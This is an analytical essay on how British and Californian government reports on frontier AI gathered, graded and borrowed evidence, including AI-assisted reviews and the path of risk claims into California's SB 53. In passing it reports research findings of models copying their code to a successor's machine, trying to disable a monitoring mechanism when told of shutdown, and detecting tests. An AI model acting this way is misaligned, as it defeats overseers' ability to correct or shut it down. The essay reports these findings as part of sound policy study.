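Reviewers increasingly hope to save time with AI instead of dropping steps. In August 2025, the Department for Business and Trade (DBT) described applying it to rapid evidence assessments. By then the British government had published *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025), a direct comparison that the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy, carried out with two departments between January and March 2024. Two junior researchers with similar experience separately reviewed the evidence on how the spread of new technology affects growth and productivity in the UK. They had the same brief and rules on which studies to include, but only one could use AI tools: ChatGPT 4, Claude 2 and two literature search services, Elicit and Consensus.

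| Phase | Human only (hours) | AI-assisted (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Finding studies | 23 | 16 |
| Selecting them | 10 | 14 |
| Analysing them | 34 | 15 |
| Synthesis | 32.5 | 18.5 |
| Revisions | 18.25 | 27 |
| Total | 117.75 | 90.5 |

The researcher with AI took 23% less time overall and saved the most time on reading and summarising papers. Some of the time saved was lost in revision, because the officials who received the first drafts thought the AI-assisted one was weaker. One reader compared it to an undergraduate essay. Claude also made mistakes when the relevant fact was hard to find, once reporting that a study did not cover the UK because the study mentioned the UK only in a footnote.

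The two reviews reached similar conclusions from very different evidence. One cited 20 studies and the other 22, with only four in common, yet four of their six explanations and two of their three conclusions had similar themes. Egan and colleagues suspect that the topic was too broad for a definitive list of studies to exist. They also point out that because only one person did each review, nobody can separate the effect of the tools from that of the researcher. The comparison is close to an anecdote as evidence about AI, and the tools are long out of date. It is better evidence of how much a rapid review can depend on who carries it out, with or without AI.

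Later experiments have tested single steps of a review. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* tested three models on screening the records of five medical reviews. At the title and abstract stage, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash kept 90–100% of the eligible studies and cut the human workload by 62–97%. Qwen 2.5 cut slightly more work but kept only 77–89%, about the level of a single human volunteer. The researchers had refined the prompts to favour recall, so a team without time to do this might do worse. Two of the reviews had only 20 and 24 eligible studies, so missing one study lowers the share kept by four or five percentage points.

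In *Using large language models to directly screen electronic databases*, Tran, Grana Possamai and colleagues (2025) used a model instead of the usual keyword filter to look for randomised trials in a month of PubMed records. If the method works at scale, teams would no longer need to narrow their searches to have fewer records to read.

Publication is too slow to keep up with new large language models. *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance* notes that most published tests of screening used models that were already outdated. In April 2026, *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* (Oami, Okada and colleagues, 2026) reported on ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all of which had newer successors by then. *Efficacy of Large Language Models for Screening of Systematic Reviews* (Shin, Hong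 and colleagues, 2026) used newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but tested them on a single review with 165 articles to screen. Old results probably understate what current models can do, but for any particular review this is a guess until someone tests it.

Some tests of data extraction are also too easy. Challener and O'Horo's *Comment on "Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System"* (2026) criticises a trial that reported perfect accuracy for a tool built on OpenAI's o3. The tool read only the first 10,000 characters of each paper and filled in seven fields, such as place and theme, that a reader could get from the abstract. None of the fields was an effect size or a number of participants, the figures a second human would check.

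Health agencies remain cautious about AI. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence asked in 2024 for transparency and human supervision, according to *Evaluating AI performance in systematic literature reviews for HEOR*. Avis (2026), who studied AI tools in rapid reviews for international development, writes that norms for evidence synthesis there differ significantly from those in health research, so a tool that performs well in one field may not suit the other.

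### From medicine to AI policy

The same caution applies to almost every number in this section, because the measurements come mainly from reviews of medical treatments. In that field the main evidence is trials, and a few curated databases index most of them. AI research is more scattered, and GO-Science says of its own annex that "many references are necessarily pre-prints". A team that searched only two academic databases might miss far more than 10% of the relevant work, as happened with cash transfers.

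Developers choose which tests of their own models to publish, so a review team could find every public document and still have a biased sample. A second screener would not help, but a quality appraisal might, if reviewers checked who ran each test and what the testers had left out. A study's age also matters, because an accurate test of a two-year-old model may describe a product that few people still use. The date of the last search can therefore be as important as its breadth.

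It is also hard to measure recall at all, because no exhaustive review exists to serve as the complete list. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count fish in a lake, and they estimate the total from the overlap between two catches. If two reviewers draw independently from the same pool and find $n_1$ and $n_2$ studies, with $m$ in common, the size of the pool is roughly

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

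For the two British reviews of technology and productivity, this gives 20 × 22 / 4, or 110 studies, and each researcher would have used about a fifth of them. The estimate is very rough because the researchers were choosing important studies rather than collecting every eligible one, and because their search tools ranked papers differently, which lowers the overlap and inflates the estimated total. Still, a broad policy question can easily have several times more relevant studies than one rapid review cites.

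### Auditing the British and Californian documents

To judge what an AI report may have missed, a reader needs to know how the search was done. The table compares the passages that explain each document's approach: the introduction to the British discussion paper, the opening of the GO-Science annex, and the summary, contents list and introduction of the Californian report.

| | UK discussion paper | GO-Science annex | California report |
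|---|---|---|---|
| Search strategy | None described | "Desktop research" and consultation of over 50 experts; no databases or search terms named | Kinds of evidence named, but no databases or search terms |
| Inclusion rules | Limits on subject only: general-purpose frontier models, with a focus on risks | Limits on subject only: the same models, with a focus on future risks | Limits on subject, plus a broad definition of evidence |
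| Screening method | None described | None described | None described |
| Quality appraisal | No formal method described; text flags some disputed findings | No formal method described; text warns about preprints, surveys and commercial interests | No formal method described; authors explain why they admit many kinds of evidence |

All three reports explain which subjects they cover, but a subject such as "frontier models" is not an inclusion rule. An inclusion rule specifies which studies count, for example "tests of models released since 2022, by any author who describes the method", so that someone else could apply it and check whether they got the same list.

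The documents are transparent in other respects. The UK government paper has more than 180 footnotes and the Californian report cites over 130 works, so a reader can check whether the source of a claim supports the text. But the reader cannot tell whether the authors set aside a contrary study or never found it. Bommasani and colleagues include a chapter on the comments they received, and their only appendix reproduces the feedback form, but their contents list has no chapter on how they gathered the research. GO-Science explains how it built its five scenarios for 2030, using workshops, a formal technique for combining uncertain factors, and advice from over 30 experts, but gives no comparable account of its desk research.

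GO-Science weighs some of its evidence informally, and does it well. Its officials warn that surveys about when AI will reach certain abilities can have small samples, poor questions and selection bias. They also note that many of those who expect human-level AI soon have a commercial interest in saying so. But the officials raise these problems only where they happen to think of them. A formal appraisal would apply the same checks to every source, including those that support the officials' own argument.

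All three documents draw on experts, and the Californian leaders asked respondents to their draft for "additional information" as well as comments. This was probably a good way to find recent work in a field with so many preprints, and a keyword search of academic databases alone would have been inadequate. Each document could still have reported how its experts were chosen, which references came from them and what other searching was done.

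Such a record need not take long. Egan and colleagues completed two reviews in about 118 and 91 hours, and for both they published their inclusion rules, their search tools, the number of studies at each stage and a reference list. One of their partners was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had published its discussion paper on frontier AI a few months earlier.

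## How the reports borrow findings and grade the evidence

Bommasani and colleagues openly based the California report's account of what models can do and how they might cause harm on the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, rather than reviewing the science of AI risk from scratch. They adopted its list of capabilities, its three categories of risk, its judgement of how strong the evidence was, and its description of the dilemma facing policymakers. This probably saved them more work than any other shortcut.

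Borrowing from the earlier review was reasonable, since 96 experts had just spent about a year on the same job. But when one review relies on another, errors in the earlier one carry over to the later one, and a legislator who reads both may mistake them for independent sources that agree.

### The International AI Safety Report

The countries at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 agreed to support a shared scientific report on AI, which Yoshua Bengio chaired. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) inspired the report and the UK's science department supported the work, according to *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), an announcement from Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded.

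*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) explains that 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated its advisory panel, but independent experts wrote the text and had full discretion over its content. It covers only what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it carries and how to reduce them. It does not assess the technology's benefits or recommend policies, so the Californian group had to supply every recommendation itself.

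In *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), first published that May, the experts found no consensus on how likely the worst outcomes were or when they might occur. The first full edition followed in January 2025. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a shorter update on capabilities and risks, came out that October, and the second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out the following February. Experts' views on the likelihood of losing control of AI still varied widely in that edition, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

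The California report, by Bommasani and colleagues, could use only the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report. Writing on that edition ended on 5 December 2024, more than six months before the California report came out. The California report covers newer models in a section of about a page.

### From a laboratory test to a legislative finding

The claim that AI could help someone carry out a biological attack went from the international report into Californian law in exactly eight months. It started with new experiments that Bengio describes, in which an AI model sometimes produced better plans for making biological weapons than human experts with internet access did. One company responded by raising its biological risk assessment for its best model from "low" to "medium".

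The international report qualifies this result. Real attempts to develop such weapons still require substantial additional resources and expertise. Nobody had yet published an evaluation of how well novices perform laboratory work under a model's instruction. One model did very well in simulated production and delivery tasks, but outsiders could not get the details of the tests. Much of the other relevant research is classified, so most readers could not check the evidence at the start of this chain.

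In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues listed biological attack among the risks with "unclear but growing" evidence. They noted that experts disagree, but their sections on current risks and recent developments omit the point about resources and expertise. They added that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a question-and-answer test. The other evidence they added consists of developers' statements about their own products. OpenAI had written that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and Anthropic had said that it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

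The California report also changes a time frame. According to the international report's key findings, some experts think the uncertain risks are decades away, while others think AI could cause societal-scale harm "within the next few years". In the California report, the second group expects it "within the next few months". The passage doesn't explain the change, which is probably a mistake. A second person checking the main claims against their source would have had a good chance of catching it.

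The next step was an analysis that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for a second hearing on SB 53, on 11 September 2025. Its main evidence on biology was a classroom exercise at MIT, rather than the international report's experiments or the virology test. Within an hour, students using chatbots had identified four potential pandemic pathogens and obtained instructions for making them. The committee doesn't mention a comparison group with only a search engine, so a reader can't tell how much the chatbots added. It first writes, cautiously, that chatbots might enable untrained attackers "at least in theory". A few pages later, defending the bill's definition of catastrophic risk, it goes beyond what the exercise, as described, supports and asserts that a frontier model can "guide a user on how to manufacture a previously unknown pathogen".

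The legislature was more cautious in the statute. In finding (j), in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it declares that "there is concern" that advanced systems "could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks", including AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Both reports list these three risks in the same order, but only after large-scale effects on the labour market, which the legislature left out.

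| Qualification in the international report | California report | Committee analysis | Finding (j) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attempts need substantial resources and expertise | Absent from the sections on risk | Absent from the passage on biology | Absent |
| Experts disagree about how near the danger is | Kept, with "years" changed to "months" | Kept in general terms | Reduced to "there is concern" |
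| Tests are immature or closed to outsiders | Kept as a general remark about AI evaluation | Absent from the passage on biology | Absent |
| Comparison with earlier technology is difficult | Becomes advice to focus on marginal risk | Advice quoted and treated as satisfied | Absent, though the Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes publicly available information |

The wording of the claim barely changed from one document to the next, but the evidence for it changed each time. Several independent studies that point the same way can be stronger evidence than one. Knowing whether these are would require comparing what each one measured, and none of the documents does that.

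The definition of loss of control also changed. Bengio uses the term for hypothetical future scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. He reports a broad consensus that AI at the time lacked the capabilities for this. Bommasani and colleagues define it as models operating "in harmful ways without the direct control of a human overseer", which could describe an ordinary fault in an unattended program. They leave the consensus out of their summary of risks, though they write later that none of the test results they cite is likely to show an immediate risk. The committee repeats their definition almost word for word but credits it to the international report.

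The committee notes that experts disagree considerably and that the worrying behaviour occurred in research settings, but it omits how often. It cites *Frontier Models Are Capable of In-Context Scheming*, by Meinke and colleagues, for an experiment in which a model due for replacement copied its code onto its successor's computer. A legislator who reads only the committee's account cannot tell whether the copying was rare or common. Bommasani and colleagues draw on related tests and report that OpenAI's o1 tried to disable a monitoring mechanism 5% of the time when it was led to believe that it would be shut down.

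### Two classes of risk

Bengio separates well-established harms from risks for which evidence is "gradually emerging". The harms include scams, sexual images made without consent, child sexual abuse material, biased or unreliable output, and privacy violations. The risks include large-scale labour effects, AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control. Bommasani and colleagues call the evidence for the harms "clear and established" and the evidence for the risks "unclear but growing".

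The label "established" means only that a harm occurs; its frequency may be unknown. Privacy violations are labelled established, for example, yet Bengio also writes that researchers had found no evidence of widespread ones. The label "growing" is ambiguous, because the number of studies can rise when more people study a harm, whatever they find.

Several risks are in neither class, including manipulation of public opinion, environmental damage and copyright infringement. The committee itself counted environmental damage and copyright infringement among the risks that had already had real-world impacts. It also added "workforce displacement" to that group, although both reports had classed large-scale labour effects as uncertain, and it cited no study for the change.

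In the 2023 British discussion paper, officials qualified claims one at a time in ordinary language, with phrases such as "hypothetical and hotly disputed". "Hypothetical" means that something has not happened, and "hotly disputed" means that experts disagree about it. Neither term describes the quality of the studies, and two readers could infer very different probabilities from the same phrase.

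Health reviewers who use GRADE rate evidence more formally, grading their certainty about each outcome separately as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low. Reviewers lower the rating for any of five problems: risk of bias, inconsistent results, indirect evidence, imprecise estimates, or signs that researchers left unfavourable results unpublished. They can also raise the rating of observational evidence, for example if the effect is very large. They give a reason for each change, so another team can dispute it.

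On this scale, the evidence about biological attack would probably rate very low. The tests measure written plans and answers to questions, which are indirect evidence about weapons, and outsiders cannot inspect all of the tests. A very low rating means that nobody can estimate the risk with confidence, but a busy legislator could easily take it to mean that the risk is small. Nearly every claim about future AI would also get the lowest rating, which would make the grades useless for choosing between risks. So Bommasani and colleagues had some reason not to rank evidence as medicine does.

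They could still have given a reason for each judgement. The IPCC has a scheme better suited to forecasting. It rates the strength of the evidence separately from the agreement among experts, and attaches probabilities to words such as "likely" (at least 66%). Although the IPCC inspired the international report, the key findings in the January 2025 edition use no such scale.

### Marginal risk

Bommasani and colleagues offer policymakers one further test. They should concentrate on marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to what people could already do with earlier technology such as a search engine. If $N_0$ people would attempt some harm without the model and a share $p_0$ would succeed, while $N_1$ would attempt it with the model and a share $p_1$ would succeed, the marginal risk is

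$$\Delta = N_1 p_1 - N_0 p_0$$

In an invented example, fraudsters make 1,000 attempts a year and 2% succeed. A new model leaves the success rate at 2% but makes fraud so cheap that attempts rise to 5,000. The marginal risk is 80 extra frauds a year (100 minus 20). Most tests of whether a model "helps" someone compare only success rates, so they would miss this increase. Bengio adds that biosecurity researchers have few standard tests even for comparing success rates.

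The committee quoted the marginal-risk advice and argued that the bill's three kinds of catastrophic risk met it, because each involved something that had previously required expert knowledge. It argued that models might make these things easier but did not measure how much easier. The test cannot screen out the risk of a model evading its developer's control, because a search engine poses no such risk. The baseline is therefore zero, and the whole risk counts as marginal, however small or speculative.

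The legislature wrote a version of the idea into the law. The definition that AGORA reproduces excludes from catastrophic risk any danger from information that is already publicly accessible in a substantially similar form. This seems the most durable use of the concept, because a court or regulator can examine a particular output without estimating a probability.

### Tobacco, oil and the early internet

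Bommasani and colleagues draw on history where studies of AI are lacking. Their first case is the internet, which its early designers built for a small community of trusted users. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a self-copying program that compromised 5–10% of all connected machines within a day. Researchers had been calling for better security since the 1970s, but by then the basic design was hard to change. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that governments should build safety in early.

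The tobacco case is about concealment. Studies linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, and the companies' own research confirmed it while they publicly stressed uncertainty. The first US regulation, in 1966, required a single line of warning on each packet. In 1998 the companies settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general for an estimated $200–240 billion over the first 25 years. Oil companies behaved similarly. Their trade association commissioned a 1968 report that linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps, but in 1980 it published a booklet that played down the danger. The paper uses these two cases to argue for compulsory disclosure and for outside checks on what companies disclose.

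They also describe more briefly the successes of pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts. By a federal estimate, seat belts have saved over 8,900 American lives a year.

These histories show that a company can know about a danger and hide it for decades, which one well-documented case is enough to establish, but they can't show how often this happens. The stated method was to concentrate on moments when regulation could have changed the outcome and to use sources written at the time, but they include no account of how the industries were chosen. The main cases all involve warnings that proved correct. If 20 new technologies attract early warnings and five of the warnings are right, a historian who studies only those five will find that delay did harm every time, and will learn nothing about what early regulation would have cost in the other 15.

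It also seems that nobody checked the details. The paper credits an early study of smoking to "Doll and Bradford", but Richard Doll's co-author was Austin Bradford Hill. It puts the cost to the United States of missing the chance to secure the internet at "millions of dollars annually", and in the next sentence puts consumers' losses at 0.9–4.1% of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions of dollars. Neither error affects the argument much, but readers who notice both will trust the other figures less.

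Some people who commented on the draft objected that AI companies are more cooperative than tobacco or oil companies were, since they already publish safety reports, let outsiders test their models and issue frameworks for managing risk. Others objected that the cases mostly described policy successes, and suggested different cases. Bommasani and colleagues reply that they do not mean to attribute the same motives to AI companies, and that it is too early to know whether the companies will keep their public commitments. They expanded the discussion of incentives and of relations between the states and the federal government, but kept the cases.

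The first objection is factually correct but does not defeat the recommendation. The report already contained a better answer than the tobacco analogy. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Bommasani helped to write, scored 14 major developers on what they disclosed. They averaged 47% for transparency about risks, 31% for how they reduce those risks, and 15% for the effects of their models after release. Developers were therefore disclosing some information voluntarily, but unevenly. The legislature made much the same argument in finding (l) of the Act, according to AGORA's copy.

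The second objection is more damaging because adding more cases from the same side would not answer it. The cases needed to include at least one technology whose early critics were wrong, or one rule that did more harm than good.

As with the biological claim, a qualification was lost in the retelling. The committee told legislators that the working group drew a parallel with an industry that "concealed its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer", but did not pass on the authors' caution about equating the companies' motives.

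### How much proof a law needs

Bengio calls the policymaker's problem an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts on thin evidence may adopt useless or unnecessary measures, but one that waits may find that capabilities have jumped and it is too late to prepare. His own report illustrates the second danger. After it was written but before it was published, OpenAI announced results for o3, including a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. He had to add a note warning readers that AI had advanced since the risk assessments were written.

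Two groups of researchers have drawn different lessons from this. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that demands for evidence can delay needed rules, and they warn against setting the standard of proof too high. *Advancing Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2025), by Bommasani and 19 co-authors, including the three leaders of the Californian group, argues for policies that produce evidence and focuses on how to meet the standard of proof. The two positions differ mainly in emphasis, and the California report cites both papers in support of evidence-generating policy.

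How high the standard should be depends on the rule. Let $p$ be the probability that a risk is real, $C$ the cost of a rule, and $B$ the harm that the rule would prevent if the risk is real. The rule is worth adopting if

$$p > \frac{C}{B}$$

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a disclosure rule costs $20 million and a licensing system costs $600 million. If the risk is real, disclosure would prevent $400 million of harm and licensing would prevent $1 billion. Disclosure is then worthwhile if the chance that the risk is real is above 5%, but licensing is worthwhile only above 60%. If the evidence suggests a 20% chance, the legislature should require disclosure and hold off on licensing.

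Casper and his co-authors are therefore right about cheap rules. Proof of harm is far more evidence than a legislature needs to require a company to publish its safety tests. The argument is weaker for expensive rules, and it fails if someone makes $B$ so large that any probability, however small, justifies any cost. For expensive rules, a legislature needs different evidence, on how bad the harm could plausibly be and whether the rule would prevent it. The repeated finding that experts disagree about loss of control, from the 2024 interim report to the 2026 edition, also supports their argument, because a government that waited for consensus would not yet have acted.

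To test the case for producing evidence with the same numbers, suppose that disclosure prevented no harm directly but reliably revealed, in time, whether the risk was real. The legislature could then adopt licensing only if the risk was real. There is a 20% chance that it is, in which case licensing would bring a net gain of $400 million. The information is therefore worth $80 million, four times the cost of the disclosure rule. This is a strong argument for the measures that Bommasani and colleagues propose, such as publishing safety practices, giving outside researchers access to models and collecting reports of harm.

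However, it depends on the evidence being reliable and arriving in time. Reports of harm provide little information about a catastrophe that has never happened, unless they include near misses. Safety tests may give false comfort because, as Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge, models can often detect when they are being tested. The information is worth at most $40 million if there is only an even chance that it is right and arrives in time.

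The information is also useless if nobody would act on it. The Californian report describes how tobacco companies tried to delay regulation by funding organisations that called for more studies. A law that only gathers evidence can serve the same purpose. Legislators can reduce that danger by deciding in advance what a given result will trigger, or by making developers demonstrate safety before they release a model. Bengio describes both approaches among the early warning and risk management systems that companies and governments are developing. In SB 53, the legislature left the triggers largely to the companies. Large developers must publish the thresholds at which they would consider a model dangerous, but they choose the thresholds themselves.

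## Who writes, who reviews and what comments change

When reviewers publish no protocol or quality ratings, a legislator has to judge their work largely by who they are. In Britain, officials wrote the papers on frontier AI and asked outside experts to comment. In California, 23 named scholars signed the report. They revised it after comments from 24 invited reviewers and more than 60 submissions on a public draft.

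### Officials as authors

The British discussion paper has no named authors. In the acknowledgements, UK government officials thank a panel of eight outside reviewers: Alexander Babuta, Yoshua Bengio, Paul Christiano, Sara Hooker, William Isaac, John McDermid, Arvind Narayanan and Irene Solaiman. They add that the paper represents neither the panel's views nor a government policy position. But they also write that the government believes AI risk needs more research, which is hard to distinguish from a policy position.

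The officials controlled the text and could reject any comment from the reviewers, including a correction. The paper has no section on review comments, so readers cannot tell what the reviewers asked for. The department is responsible for errors and accountable to Parliament through its ministers, but an MP is far more likely to ask about a policy than about a doubtful citation.

This model suits a tight deadline because eight people who disagree can all comment without having to settle on a text. But many readers will take a list of eminent reviewers as an endorsement, even with a disclaimer underneath.

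GO-Science officials wrote their annex in the same way but disclosed more about whom they had consulted, naming 50 people and where each worked. Fifteen worked at companies that develop AI. Seven of those were at Google DeepMind, including its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and others were at Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft.

The officials had a good reason to include company staff, because independent experts generally cannot see how the most advanced models work inside. They also warn about commercial interests in the same annex. On one question, they help readers take those interests into account by linking an opinion to a type of employer. They report that several people at the leading companies thought some form of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans at most cognitive tasks) was possible within 5–10 years, while other experts did not think it was possible at all.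 This is more useful than a general warning, and the officials could have done it throughout.

### Scholars as authors

Bommasani and colleagues list the Californian report's 23 authors as three co-leads, two lead writers, five senior advisers and a writing and editing group of 13. Fourteen are from Stanford, five from Berkeley and four from the Carnegie Endowment. All worked in a personal capacity, so none of the three institutions has to defend the report.

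The co-leads also kept control of the text. In the plan that the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models published in December 2024, they gave themselves the job of incorporating feedback and publishing the final version. They were still not fully independent of the governor, because he had chosen all three. They also thank him and his colleagues for engaging with them on the report, but don't explain what that involved.

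Scholars who sign a report risk their reputations if it contains errors, but when 23 people sign, each bears only a small share of the blame. Members of the writing and editing group did work ranging from first drafts to analysing feedback, and the published credits do not link anyone to a particular chapter. The misnamed epidemiologist and the change from "years" to "months" described earlier both reached the final text. Reviewers of a policy report may concentrate on the argument and leave the citations to the authors, or the authors may have introduced the mistakes after the review.

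The 24 reviewers read a draft before the public saw it. Ten were at Berkeley and one was at Stanford, so nearly half worked at the co-leads' universities. Unlike the British annex, the list gives no AI company as a reviewer's employer.

Authors can be independent of the commissioner, of the companies that a law would regulate, or of conclusions they have already published. The Californian authors were more independent of their commissioner than the British officials were, and they were also, at least formally, largely independent of the companies. Their earlier publications make it more doubtful that they were independent of their own previous conclusions.

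### The same names on several lists

The published lists of authors, reviewers and contributors show how often the same people appear across them. For the international report, this comparison uses the January 2025 edition.

| First list | Second list | People on both |
|---|---|---|
| California authors (23) | International AI Safety Report (96) | 4: Bommasani, Liang, Raji, Song |
| California reviewers (24) | International AI Safety Report (96) | 3: Bengio, Narayanan, Newman |
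| Reviewers of the UK discussion paper (8) | International AI Safety Report (96) | 3: Bengio, McDermid, Narayanan |
| Named contributors to the UK annex (50) | International AI Safety Report (96) | 4: Hinton, Jennings, Margetts, McDermid |
| Reviewers of the UK discussion paper (8) | California reviewers (24) | 2: Bengio, Narayanan |
| Named contributors to the UK annex (50) | California authors and reviewers (47) | None |
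| California authors (23) | *Advancing Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (20) | 8: Bommasani, Chayes, Cuéllar, Ho, Li, Liang, Singer, Song |
| California reviewers (24) | *Advancing Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (20) | 2: Narayanan, Stoica |

One explanation for the repeated names is that few people know enough about frontier AI to do this work. The capture-recapture formula, used to estimate the number of fish in a lake, gives a rough size for the pool. With eight British reviewers, 24 Californian ones and two in common, the estimate is 8 × 24 / 2, or 96 people. If the pool were that small, repeated names would be unavoidable.

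The British annex does not fit this explanation. If officials had drawn its 50 contributors at random from the same 96 people as California's 47 authors and reviewers, the two lists would share about 24 names, but they share none. This is partly because most of the annex's contributors worked in Britain. But the comparison suggests that many people are qualified and that governments keep returning to a few famous ones.

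A government that consults Bengio and Narayanan, the two people whose names recur most often, hears a real disagreement. Bengio has warned of extreme risks from AI, while Narayanan is known for criticising exaggerated claims about it.

The overlap with *Advancing Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* is more troubling because that paper concerns what governments should do. All three co-leads, both lead writers and three of the five senior advisers co-wrote it, although nobody in the writing and editing group did. Bommasani and colleagues also cite it to explain what they mean by evidence-based policy. Most of the people in charge of the California report had therefore already endorsed its approach in print.

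They may have endorsed the approach because it is right, and a governor who wants experts will mostly find people with published opinions. Still, authors with a stake in an approach are poorly placed to judge objections to it. Some respondents to the draft questioned how policy can rest on evidence when companies hold most of the information. Bommasani and colleagues list these comments under requests for clarity and describe them as "confusion", but they call objections to other chapters critiques. The respondents who raised this point may have understood the approach and disagreed with it.

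A commissioner can reduce the problem with little extra work by appointing one co-lead who has argued for a different approach, or by inviting any author who disagrees to add a signed dissent.

### Interests and balance

Fei-Fei Li, the best known of the three co-leads, argued in *Fortune* in August 2024 that SB 1047 would harm open-source developers and academic research. She co-founded the AI company World Labs and, according to CalMatters (2025), was once chief AI scientist at Google Cloud. A supporter of the bill could fairly complain that Newsom asked one of its opponents to help design the alternative on the same day he vetoed it.

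There are several reasons to doubt that Li's views tilted the draft against regulation. Li was one of three co-leads, and the reviewers included Bengio and the law professor Lawrence Lessig, who had both publicly supported the bill. Other supporters of the failed bill also responded well to the draft. CalMatters quotes praise from Wiener, the bill's sponsor, and from Koji Flynn-Do of the Secure AI Project, a group that had backed it. Daniel Kokotajlo, another supporter, thought the draft "seems like progress" but wanted more specific proposals.

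Readers can more easily allow for an opinion published under someone's own name than for a financial interest, which they may not know about. The title page of the California report lists Li only under Stanford, like the other Stanford authors, and the acknowledgements do not mention anyone's shareholdings, advisory posts or research funding. A line for each author would have answered most questions about such interests. The UK discussion paper gives even less information, since its acknowledgements do not include the eight reviewers' employers.

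British critics objected mainly to who was left out. Shortly before the summit, more than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and individuals complained in an open letter to the prime minister that the event sidelined the workers and communities most affected by AI and dwelt on speculative dangers. The discussion paper partly answers the second complaint, because it covers job losses, bias and damage to public information before loss of control. The annex supports the first complaint, because GO-Science thanks no trade union or consumer group there by name.

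### How California collected comments

The December plan mentioned possible workshops and online sessions as well as written comments. The form that Bommasani and colleagues used for written comments had five optional questions, none directly about errors in the draft. Respondents could say what they valued in the draft, what would affect California's path on AI, where scientists struggle to agree, how Californians could benefit, and which publications the authors should read.

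Academia, industry and civil society each sent at least a quarter of the submissions (15 or more), so government bodies and everyone else together sent at most a quarter. These shares don't show how many people or companies each submission represented.

The group promised to report responses only in aggregate. Anonymity may have made some respondents franker, but it prevents readers from seeing who wanted what. For example, Bommasani and colleagues report that some comments defended compute thresholds and others attacked them. A legislator would want to know whether the attacks came from companies that such a threshold would cover. The form included an optional question about each respondent's sector, so the authors could have broken down the main disagreements by sector without naming anyone.

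Some organisations published their own submissions, including the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group; the Greenlining Institute (2025), which works for communities of colour; the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation whose staff commented in a personal capacity; and two industry bodies. Groups with policy staff are the most likely to publish, so these are not a representative sample of all submissions. They are still the best way to judge what the comment round achieved, because readers can compare each request with the final text.

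### Requests that match a change

Bommasani and colleagues attribute their revisions to feedback, further review and the pace of change in AI, without separating the three. A comment is therefore most likely to have caused a change when the change is specific and the authors would probably not have made it otherwise.

The clearest example concerns free speech. Under the First Amendment, American courts may strike down laws that force companies to speak. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025) pointed out that the draft weighed disclosure rules against privacy, security, trade secrets and innovation, but should also address this problem. The final version adds "expression" to that list and explains that reporting duties may compel speech. The authors record the addition among their changes, and their references include CDT's guide to the subject. A comment of this kind very probably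 led to the revision, though another respondent may have raised the same point.

A second match involves the phrase "safe harbor". In the California report it means legal protection for outside researchers who test a model for safety, but other proposals use it to mean protection from lawsuits for the companies that build models. Arnold, Bullock and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report*, warned that limiting companies' liability is a gamble while nobody knows how large the risks are or how to control them. Bommasani and colleagues added a two-sentence footnote to the final version clarifying that they meant researchers, which prevents a lobbyist from citing the report in favour of immunity for developers.

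Respondents disagreed about thresholds. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, a submission named after the document it discusses, defended training compute as a measure. They argued that it tracks advanced capabilities fairly well, is difficult to evade, and lets most developers know whether a law covers them. They worried mainly that any number will go out of date. They thought SB 1047's would have done so, because the bill's final version allowed no updates to its scope except an adjustment for inflation. Other respondents wanted the draft report to dismiss compute thresholds more firmly.

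The final text criticizes training-compute thresholds more strongly than the draft did. It explains that algorithms keep getting more efficient, so a threshold may need frequent updates. Developers are also shifting computing power from training models to running them, which a training threshold does not count. They can use a large model to train a smaller one that performs nearly as well. This technique, called distillation, makes it hard to say how much compute the smaller model took.

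Arnold and Bernardo had named all three developments themselves, but as reasons to update a compute threshold. The two sides ended up closer than their tone suggests, since both would use compute as a first filter and combine it with something else. Arnold and Bernardo preferred to combine it with tests of what a model can do. Bommasani and colleagues also put more stress on updating, and want legislators to be able to replace the measure as well as the number. They did not add the four further criteria requested for choosing a threshold, such as how easily a company could evade it, and still discuss three.

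### Requests that failed

Bullock and Arnold (2025) had less success with three requests on whistleblower protection, made in a submission under the same title. They asked the authors not to suggest that the law should protect employees who report a danger only if the company has broken its own policy. Such a rule would reward companies for weak policies, because a company whose policy commits it to little would rarely break it. They also asked for a reference to section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, which already protects public and private employees who report lawbreaking. Finally, they proposed a government hotline or office to receive reports about AI.

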